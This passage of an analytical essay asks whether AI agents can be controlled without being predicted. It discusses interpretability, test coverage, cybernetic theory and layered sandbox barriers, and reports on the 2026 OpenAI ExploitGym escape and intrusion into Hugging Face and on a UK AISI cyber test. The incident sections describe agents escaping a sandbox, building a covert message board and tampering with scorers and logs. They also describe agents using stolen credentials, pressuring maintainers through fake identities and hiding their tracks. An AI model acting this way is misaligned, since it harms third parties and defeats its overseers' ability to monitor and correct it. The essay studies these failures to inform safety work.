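The proof also leaves room for useful but imperfect predictions. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can beat chance, and cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on physical processes that nobody can predict in detail but whose large-scale behaviour is predictable. He also quotes two people who think much about even a superintelligence would remain predictable. Bostrom expected to forecast much from the values its makers gave it, and the physicist Michael Nielsen suggested starting with what the laws of physics rule out. Bostrom's forecasts concern the fate of civilisations and would not help anyone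 decide which folders an agent may open. Nielsen's suggestion is more practical, because an operator can also ask what an agent's surroundings rule out.

Yampolskiy also draws support from Rice's theorem in computer science. Under this theorem, no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour. But engineers regularly prove that particular programs behave as required, usually by writing them in a way that makes the proof possible. The obstacle to doing the same for large language models is that nobody writes them this way, rather than Rice's theorem itself.

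A system's skill can make it unpredictable even if it is not smarter than its operators in general. According to Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, a system that is less competent overall may still surprise people if it searches among options that they find difficult to handle. A cyber agent could do this by patiently trying thousands of tedious combinations. The argument fails in very simple, closed settings such as noughts and crosses, where any careful adult knows perfect play and no machine can surprise them with something better, but a computer network with an internet connection is not such a setting.

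### Opacity: behaviour that nobody wrote

If a conventional program deletes files, somebody can search its code for the instruction that does so, but a language model has no such instruction to find. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared training a model to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions but do not design the structure that results. When they look inside, they see billions of numbers. Amodei argued that because developers do not understand how these models work, they cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour, and so find it hard to rule out.

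Researchers had made progress by then. Early studies of models that process images found individual neurons, the network's small processing units, that responded to things like cars or wheels. Language models were harder to interpret because most of their neurons respond to a mix of unrelated ideas, which lets a model represent more concepts than it has neurons. A technique called a sparse autoencoder partly separates these ideas by finding combinations of neurons, called features, that each represent one idea. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

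Researchers could also trace how some features affected one another. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". When researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Amodei hoped that such methods would become an "MRI for AI", a scan that could reveal lying, power-seeking and other faults before a model was released. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei was willing to bet on the full scan within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful systems might arrive first.

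Two of the leading research teams have since moved away from trying to explain models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had aimed to understand a model fully by breaking it into parts and describing how they interact. The team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey explains that developers increasingly need interpretability to investigate misbehaviour and to catch it as it happens, partly because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

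One newer approach translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy gets a snapshot of the model's internal activity as a long list of numbers and describes it in words. The second gets only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to carry information about that activity.

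Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It helped diagnose some worrying behaviour and revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Other methods supported these findings, which matters because the tool's training rewards descriptions that are good for reconstruction and does not directly reward true ones. Still, the descriptions became more informative during training, and automated investigators with the tool were better at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

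According to Lindsey, Anthropic now monitors models in use with tools that turn their internal activity into text, but these tools are not reliable enough to be the main line of defence. A narrower method is to train a probe, a small program that looks for one pattern in the internal activity. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, and that probes can detect it with little computation while the model works. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the result. Even if the probes work as well as reported, they detect a kind of cheating that the researchers already knew to look for, and do not predict what new ways of cheating an agent might find.

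Several popular interpretability methods can also give plausible explanations of a network that has random weights and has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a similar false result in a 2009 experiment, in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions, because it made so many comparisons that some matched by chance. The paper recommends that researchers test each explanation against specific alternatives and state how uncertain it is.

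A scan that finds nothing is even weaker evidence. Neel Nanda, who led the rethinking at Google DeepMind, is optimistic that interpretability can demonstrate misalignment, but adds that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). If researchers recognise only some of a model's concepts, a harmful plan may involve the others.

The tools are also least developed for the systems most relevant here. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the DeepMind team's view that most existing techniques work poorly on large models acting as agents over long chains of thought. Henry also read the two main reports on the July 2026 intrusion and found no sign that anyone had examined the model's internal activity, during the incident or afterwards. The investigators worked mainly from what the agents had written.

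Some researchers think the difficulty is overstated. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises recent work in which Goodfire argues that individual neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed. In one test, removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent, which suggests that its predictions depend mostly on a small share of the activity at any moment. Nobody outside the leading companies knows whether this holds for their unpublished designs. If it does, reading a model may become much easier, but operators could know what each neuron does on familiar text and still be unable to predict what the whole model will do in an unfamiliar situation.

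### Coverage: situations that no test included

If an operator can switch each of an agent's 20 permissions on or off, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. A company that tested 1,000 of them would have covered less than 0.1 per cent, even before varying the task, the files or the other programs on the network.

This overstates the problem in one respect, since most settings are uninteresting variations on one another. Software testers often concentrate on pairs of settings, because many faults appear when two particular ones are combined. An agent may be safe if it can only read confidential files or only send email, but an agent that can do both might leak the files. Fewer than a dozen well-chosen tests can cover every pair among the 20 permissions. But these tests cannot cover every order in which an agent might use its permissions, and its plan may depend on five or six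 steps taken in a particular order. With 10 tools, there are a million possible six-step sequences.

Agents also help create the situations they face. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, notes that AI systems can now browse the internet, write and run code, and collaborate with other agents. An agent that writes a program has a tool that did not exist when testing began. An agent that receives messages from 50 others may get suggestions that none of them would have produced alone, and testing each agent separately would miss these.

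The published research has the same limitation. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. None scored highly on whether its findings would carry over to real use, one of the review's criteria. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results reveal little about what current systems can do. The review's explanation for the shortfall is less dated: for the most dangerous properties, it may be impossible to run a fully realistic test responsibly. For example, testers would have to give an agent access to a real hospital to be certain whether it would attack one. They use imitations instead, and a model that recognises the imitation may behave differently.

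*AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of May and June*, a round-up of research from 2026, includes work showing that more realistic tests, such as replayed real conversations and simulated deployments, measure misbehaviour more accurately. But a replay can only cover situations that have already happened, and a newly released tool has no history to replay.

Repeated testing does not solve the problem either. If an agent completes 300 independent test runs without a serious failure, the tester can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, but only for runs like the ones tested. An insurer can forecast next year's car accidents without knowing who will crash, because next year's drivers and roads will be much like this year's. A new model with new permissions may not resemble the old one closely enough for such a forecast.

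### Does control require understanding?

People who think operators must understand what they control sometimes cite two results from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby contributed to both and published one of them, the law of requisite variety, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in 1956.

By variety, Ashby meant the number of distinct states something can take. A regulator faces a number of possible disturbances and has a number of possible responses. Suppose that under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then:

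number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Ashby wrote that only variety can destroy variety, meaning that a regulator needs more responses to further reduce the number of possible outcomes. With 3 responses to 12 disturbances, it cannot hold the outcomes to fewer than 4. Each response can bring at most one disturbance to any given outcome, so at most 3 of the 12 disturbances can lead to the same outcome. To get the same outcome every time, the regulator needs 12 responses.

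An operator who can only let an agent continue or halt it can still stop an agent with hundreds of methods by acting in time, despite what Ashby's law seems to imply. The law applies only when different disturbances have different outcomes under the same response. Halting the agent in time breaks that condition because every attempt ends with a stopped agent. Ashby knew that simple barriers could have this effect and gave the example of a tortoise's shell, which reduces all sorts of blows and bites to almost nothing.

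The law requires more of operators who want the agent to keep working. They must allow good methods and block bad ones, so they need at least as many responses as there are cases to treat differently, and enough information to tell the cases apart.

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, whose title became a slogan. Their regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. They call a regulator good if it makes the outcomes vary as little as possible. They proved that the simplest good regulators always give the same response to the same state. This is because a regulator that sometimes gave response A and sometimes response B in one state, with different outcomes, could make the outcomes more uniform by always giving whichever response led to the more common outcome.

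In the theorem, "model" means only that the system's state determines the regulator's response. A thermostat that switches the heating on below 20 degrees meets this standard without representing anything about walls, weather or heat. A wedge that holds a door open also meets it, because it does the same thing in every state. A regulator can also count as "good" without doing what an operator would want. For example, a heating system that kept a room at a steady 45 degrees would count as perfect. The theorem also assumes that the regulator can respond to the system's true state, which the operators of an opaque agent may be unable to do.

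John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) makes similar criticisms and offers a stronger result. In this version, the regulator receives data about the system and must store a summary before learning which of many possible problems it has to solve. If the problems are varied enough, the best summary must preserve all the relevant information the data contain about the system, which is much closer to what most people mean by a model. People who supervise a general-purpose agent are in a similar position, because they do not know which failure they will have to deal with. But the result describes an ideal regulator, and operators may be satisfied with an adequate one.

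Operators who want to allow useful work and prevent harm need to tell the two apart, and the less they understand the agent, the more often they will get it wrong. This practical case for understanding is more modest than the claim that operators must be able to predict an agent before they can control it, which neither cybernetic result shows.

### Can operators contain what they cannot predict?

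On one view, operators can ignore an agent's methods and concentrate on what it can touch. We rely every day on things whose behaviour we can't predict in detail. A bank does not know what its cashiers will do each afternoon, but it limits how much money they can reach. Aircraft engineers do not know which gusts a wing will meet, so they build it to withstand one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service. A sealed room holds whatever is inside, provided the walls are strong enough.

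The best objection to the claim that unpredictability makes AI agents dangerous is that people can rule out some actions without understanding how a system chooses its methods. This objection is partly right. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice who cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but is certain that it won't knock the board over, because it has no arm.

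The comparisons with cashiers and aircraft offer limited reassurance. A cashier works at human speed, fears prison and cannot be copied a thousand times overnight. A wing is safe because engineers have studied gusts for decades and because gusts are not directed at its weakest points, whereas a capable agent trying to finish a task may search for weak points in the controls on it.

Suppose an agent's sandbox has 100 possible escape routes, each closed with 99 per cent reliability. A random accident that affects one route has a 1 per cent chance of hitting an open one. An agent that tries every route needs only one to be open. If the routes fail independently, there is a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, chance that all are closed, so the agent escapes about 63 per cent of the time.

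A second barrier on each of the 100 routes greatly raises the chance that all of them are closed. If the second barrier is also 99 per cent reliable and fails independently of the first, both fail together only once in 10,000 times. The chance that every route is closed is then 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. This is the argument for layers of protection, which do not require operators to predict which route the agent will try.

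It requires the barriers to fail independently, and the benefit shrinks quickly if they don't. The 30 per cent in this table is invented.

| Barriers on each route | Chance that a given route is closed | Chance that all 100 are closed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99% | 37% |
| Two that fail independently | 99.99% | 99% |
| Two, where the second fails 30% of the time once the first has failed | 99.7% | 74% |
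| Two with exactly the same flaws | 99% | 37% |

Barriers often share flaws. They may run on the same software, accept the same password or depend on the same overworked administrator. Sienicki and Sienicki warn more generally that institutions' failures may become correlated when they rely on shared models and infrastructure. A monitor built from the same model as the agent could have the same blind spots.

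A capable adversary can link barriers that have no flaw in common. Once it has passed the first, it may have gained information or access that helps with the second, and it can choose where to concentrate its effort. Tests of each barrier by itself would not reveal this. (Correlation can also help. If the 100 single barriers all tended to fail on the same rare occasions, the chance that everything was closed would be higher than 37 per cent, and at most 99 per cent. The damage comes from correlation between two barriers on the same route.)

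The calculation also assumes that somebody has listed all the routes. If there is a 101st route that nobody thought of, it has no barrier, and the chance that every route is closed drops to zero, however good the barriers on the other 100 are. Agents found an unforeseen route in the July intrusion. Operators who give up on predicting an agent's methods therefore still have to understand its surroundings well enough to identify every route.

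Physical separation reduces that burden, because a computer with no network connection has no network routes to list. It also limits what the agent can do. An agent that checks old software for flaws can do much of its work on an isolated copy, but one that books travel or maintains a live website needs network connections, and its operators have to guard each one.

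## What happened when OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of its agents escaped from their sandbox, reached the internet and broke into the servers that run Hugging Face's live service. Nobody told them to do this. They were trying to pass the test and broke in to look for something that would help.

Hugging Face published its account of the incident in July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. On the same day, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It had investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

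### A test with the safeguards off

The test was ExploitGym, a cyber evaluation with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a specific weakness and must build a working attack from that weakness to retrieve a flag. Under the instructions, getting the flag any other way counts as a failure. Some tasks are impossible, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a weakness is serious enough to exploit. According to METR, the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be exploited through the given weakness.

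OpenAI runs such tests to learn the most a model can do and which safeguards it will need, so it switched off the classifiers that usually block high-risk hacking. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models also had "reduced cyber refusals", meaning they were less likely than usual to refuse high-risk hacking tasks. The agents ran without the standing instructions that OpenAI's products use to keep models within bounds, and without the second model that can review risky actions. OpenAI already monitored chains of thought in many of its training runs but not in these evaluations, so the sandbox was the main remaining barrier.

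The sandbox had no direct internet connection. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that fetched software packages from outside, which made the service a possible way out of the sandbox. All the agents shared this service, and it did not keep their activity separate, so agents that were supposed to work alone could notice one another.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with the normal safeguards. As far as METR could tell, the research model had not been trained to obey every request or built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour.

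### The warnings OpenAI missed

The trouble began in training, during tasks unrelated to hacking. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files it could not open. After reasoning for a long time, it tried to get internet access through the package service. The attempt failed but left a file behind. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents were using information from the board to reach the internet.

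OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The warning did not lead to an effective response |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
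| 5 July | After agents overloaded the service and it failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The known flaw was closed | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations |

The decision on 27 June is the hardest to defend. The responders already knew which evaluation was responsible and that its agents were communicating. Agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before, and they kept it for more than a week. Yet OpenAI reports that its incident leaders did not realize that the message board existed or why it mattered when they dealt with the failure in July.

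In July, the responders closed the hole and changed the credentials, as they might have after a human break-in. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. But they put the same research model back to work. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when agents could use the board and reach the internet, so the model may have kept the habit after the messages were gone. Within a day of the restart, agents were back on the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw.

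### How separate agents became a group

Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for help in the rebuilt service. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 messages. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and by 13 July about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files without permission.

Within hours, the group had found a shortcut that produced the correct flag for any task, and an agent could have received full marks by submitting that flag. However, some agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether an agent found the flag through the intended weakness. They concluded that a grader would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the second check.

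The agents therefore spent days trying to make their cheating look honest. They worked on replacing the programs they were meant to attack with easier ones, altering the records of their own actions, and tampering with the scorer, the automated system that marked their answers. Agents that had already seen their flag called themselves "poisoned", because they thought the record would give them away. One of these agents had an unusually large reasoning budget and became a coordinator. METR estimates that it issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

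Some agents volunteered for experiments that could crash their own run or make their task impossible to finish, because the results might help the other agents. When one volunteer hesitated, another agent argued that the volunteer was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the information would help hundreds. This is surprising because the agents were trained to finish their own tasks. One possible explanation is that OpenAI had also trained them to collaborate, in settings where helping other agents was useful.

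The agents were poorly organised as a group. They overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause, and one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. METR believes the group reached some milestones that no agent could have reached alone, but it could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. During the period METR studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer.

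### The intrusion

Some agents thought that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test or records of earlier attempts. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' working credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the message board. Early the next morning, the same agent used an unknown flaw to get confidential information from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join in.

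That afternoon, an agent ran its own commands on one of Hugging Face's servers. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access to several clusters (groups of connected servers). About 700 agents took part. METR looked separately at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them joined it.

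By 13 July, the agents had run commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. They had also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging system. One agent proposed a change to the company's private code with a misleading description, but the change never went into use.

Hugging Face later published a detailed timeline, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026). The company recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, or nearly three a minute. The earliest were preparations on other people's systems. The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test called CyberGym. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models and datasets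 on its site.

The agents did much less damage than their credentials would have allowed, largely because they were looking for information about a test. One agent noticed that it could delete or restart Hugging Face's running servers and chose not to on ethical grounds, but it kept using stolen credentials.

The attack was already fading when Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Many of them, including all the main coordinators, had stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs, but does not know what.

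### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI models that sort through its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack driven "end to end" by an autonomous system of AI agents. The company did not yet know which model was behind them. It had first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. OpenAI had switched off similar safeguards for the attacking agents. Hugging Face then used an open model on its own computers.

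OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned back to the company's own network. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI staff to agents taking over one of its research clusters. Some of these agents ran on yet another internal model and used material that earlier agents left behind.

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day. On 20 July, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. They called Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced the connection the next day.

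OpenAI took a week after the intrusion ended to discover that its own agents were responsible, and it found out only because they had attacked OpenAI as well. Hugging Face might have made the connection anyway from the server name. OpenAI could not have used an off switch to protect Hugging Face, because it did not know there was anything to stop.

Schneier on Security asked why nobody was prosecuting OpenAI under US computer crime law, and compared the case with the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that also escaped. A reader replied that prosecutors had proved intent in the Morris case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. The law may be hard to apply to harm that an AI agent chose and no person intended.

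### The agents knew it was out of bounds

METR checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found no case in which an agent decided that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. One agent wrote that its user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

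One agent could easily override another's doubts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover them. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although no person had authorised it.

A few agents refused to take part. One looked at the message board, called the activity clearly unethical and left. Another agent asked the group whether it could email a real researcher to request access to a dataset. A second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access, and the first obeyed. The agent that objected still had ethical limits, but they were strange, because it had also found the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face.

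No agent warned a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered doing so. Some thought that reporting the problem was not their job, and others saw no way to report it. Developers could easily give agents a way to report problems, but agents would still have to choose to use it.

The agents put more effort into deceiving the scorer than into deceiving people. METR found altered records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, and all the alterations were small, obvious tests of the technique. OpenAI stated that no attempt it observed had changed the logs its graders and monitors use. This seems to conflict with METR's finding, since METR got its transcripts from OpenAI. The two organisations may have meant different records, but neither report explains the difference.

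### Were they after the answers or the scorer?

OpenAI's first statement described the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution", and its technical report also presents the attack as an attempt to find solutions online. Hugging Face reached the same conclusion from its logs. METR, however, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

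METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
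| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the program they were meant to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent of these agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30 per cent. These motives are sometimes hard to tell apart, because an agent might want a record of an earlier attempt either to copy the answer or to see how the attempt was marked. METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully. Still, its account, unlike the other, explains why agents that already had the right flag kept going. OpenAI accepts, in the summary it published alongside its technical report, that many agents continued the attack because of what they believed about the scorer.

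How to prevent another attack depends on the agents' motive. If the agents were only looking for solutions, OpenAI could prevent another attack by making sure none were available online. That would have done little to stop agents that already had the flag and were worried about how they had obtained it. Telling those agents exactly how the scorer worked might have ended the attack on Hugging Face, but only because they would have cheated immediately, which would have made the test result worthless.

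The attack would also have been hard to predict, because the agents believed in a check that OpenAI was not using. An OpenAI engineer who knew that the agents were trying to get a high score, that they had the flag, and exactly how the scorer worked, but not that they held this belief, would reasonably have expected them to submit the flag and stop. As with o3, behaviour depended on what the model believed about the grader. The agents wrote openly about the check in their chains of thought, but no monitor was reading them.

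### What caused it

OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, had never been solved by any model. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. We would expect this if agents mostly look for illicit routes when they cannot succeed honestly.

This explanation is hard to separate from others, since hard tasks also lead to longer reasoning, which OpenAI linked to unsanctioned activity. We also do not know whether all 198 tasks are impossible. They make up a smaller share of the test than the 30 to 40 per cent that its creators suspect is impossible. The creators' estimate may be too high, or models may have "solved" some impossible tasks by cheating, since OpenAI's scorer did not check how they got the flag.

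Impossible tasks explain why the agents looked for another route, but not why they chose such extreme ones. OpenAI also blames the models' persistence, their willingness to adopt goals from one another, and training that had rewarded shortcuts. It thinks the message boards grew out of training the models to work in teams. An agent would leave a note for itself in a shared system, another would find it, and both would discover that they could cooperate.

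The technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that resulted from a rare combination of events. The conditions behind the incident were not rare, though the route into Hugging Face may well have been. The agents that lacked a spreadsheet's files and a protein database in May had also faced tasks they could not finish, and they too had tried to break out or contact other agents. Some critics instead put most of the blame on poor containment, and their objection also applies to the British test.

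### Would the usual safeguards have stopped it?

OpenAI argues that we can learn little about its products from the incident, and it has some good evidence. ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could reduce attacks on infrastructure a hundredfold. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on some of the agents' transcripts and reports that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. OpenAI says that its present chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

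The hundredfold fall is the most impressive result, but the same reduction among the 700 attackers would still have left seven. That might have been enough, since a single agent found both the exposed credentials and the first way into Hugging Face, but seven agents would have had far less of one another's work to build on. The experiments were preliminary and do not show whether such a small group would have succeeded.

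The claim about monitoring needs more caution because OpenAI improved its monitors for its review of the incident, when it already knew what to look for, and the next incident may look different. Monitoring also depends on people acting on alerts. The people who received the 27 June alert understood where the activity came from but let the run continue.

OpenAI's remedies partly address this. By August, it required chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in training or evaluation. For the most serious alerts, staff now have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, or they are expected to pause the activity. This shifts the burden of proof, since in June staff needed a reason to stop the run. The company is also working on systems that would stop an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

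OpenAI is also rebuilding its sandboxes so that agents doing high-risk work cannot reach the internet, even through another service. It is adding two layers of network controls so that a single unknown flaw should no longer be enough to let an agent out. In training, it plans to reward models that recognise a broken task and stop or ask for help, and to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. These changes address the right causes, but OpenAI has published no test of how well they work together.

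### What the investigators could not see

Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They spoke to nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, which they believe cover more than 90 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board.

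OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read came from the last week. That left out the behaviour in training in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigation also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its remedies. The investigators could not confirm OpenAI's technical report because they had not seen it before publication. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the investigators' own report, but they say they disclosed any other removal that mattered to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish for companies to keep inviting outside investigators influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions.

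Many transcripts were also millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had to let AI agents do most of the reading. These agents made mistakes that took time to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

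Their understanding of events changed with each visit. The first set of transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity, and they did not learn that agents had successfully altered records until the third visit. They still could not work out why some agents linked Hugging Face to the programs they had to attack. They also could not run the main model themselves to see whether it would act the same way again, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

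## What did the UK test show, and did the model know its targets were real?

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in a cyber evaluation run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) took action against real people and organisations on the open internet. Nearly all of this came from Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, which described the people it was attacking as characters in the exercise. METR could not rerun the model behind the Hugging Face attack, but AISI could rerun this one. If the model had honestly mistaken its targets for fictional ones, telling it they were real should have stopped the attacks. Both AISI and Anthropic have since tried this.

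### The test and the attack

The agents had to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, the institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing practice network with a new one. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as OpenAI had in its own test. Unlike OpenAI's agents, which had to break out of their sandbox first, these agents could reach outsiders from the start.

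Agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against outsiders in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent to complete its task through a public software project unrelated to the test.

The agent tried to get the project to accept a change containing malicious code. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, then used several invented identities to press one of them to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also contacted people directly and tried to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run harmful code.

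The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was also suspicious of the code opened it only inside an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI found no real-world harm, although some of the actions had limited effects. It acknowledged that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant, since no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

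On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious change. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. This was a fast response compared with OpenAI's, which took a week to work out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. But the behaviour had begun three days before the alert, and the monitoring was designed to detect unusual traffic, not agents exceeding their task. An agent that did the same things without using Tor might have continued for longer.

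AISI then worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. AISI also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### How often did it happen?

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
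|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | about 11 to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | about 1 to 15% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | about 0 to 8% |

The interval shows which underlying rates fit the count reasonably well. The last row is weak evidence about any one of the five models, because the models averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that misbehaves in 20 per cent of runs would still have about a 13 per cent chance of nine clean runs.

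The intervals also assume that the runs were independent, and some were not. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and other material, and later agents found and used these. The real uncertainty is therefore wider than the table suggests. If three of the nine Mythos 5 runs had gone wrong only because of this material (an invented figure), the rate without it would be 6 in 43, or 14 per cent. The higher, observed rate may still be the relevant one for a company that runs many agents, since its agents could also find what earlier ones had left.

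These rates do not apply to ordinary use. The agents faced hard hacking tasks with the classifiers off, and AISI says the models it tested are not commercially available in that configuration. But the test conditions may resemble some customers' use more closely than the general public's. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation for defensive security work, and iTnews reports that this version lacks the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, its public counterpart.

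### What the institute blames

AISI's first explanation is persistence. The agents had standing instructions to keep trying different methods if their first approach failed. A human contestant would take this as advice about the puzzle, not as permission to deceive a stranger.

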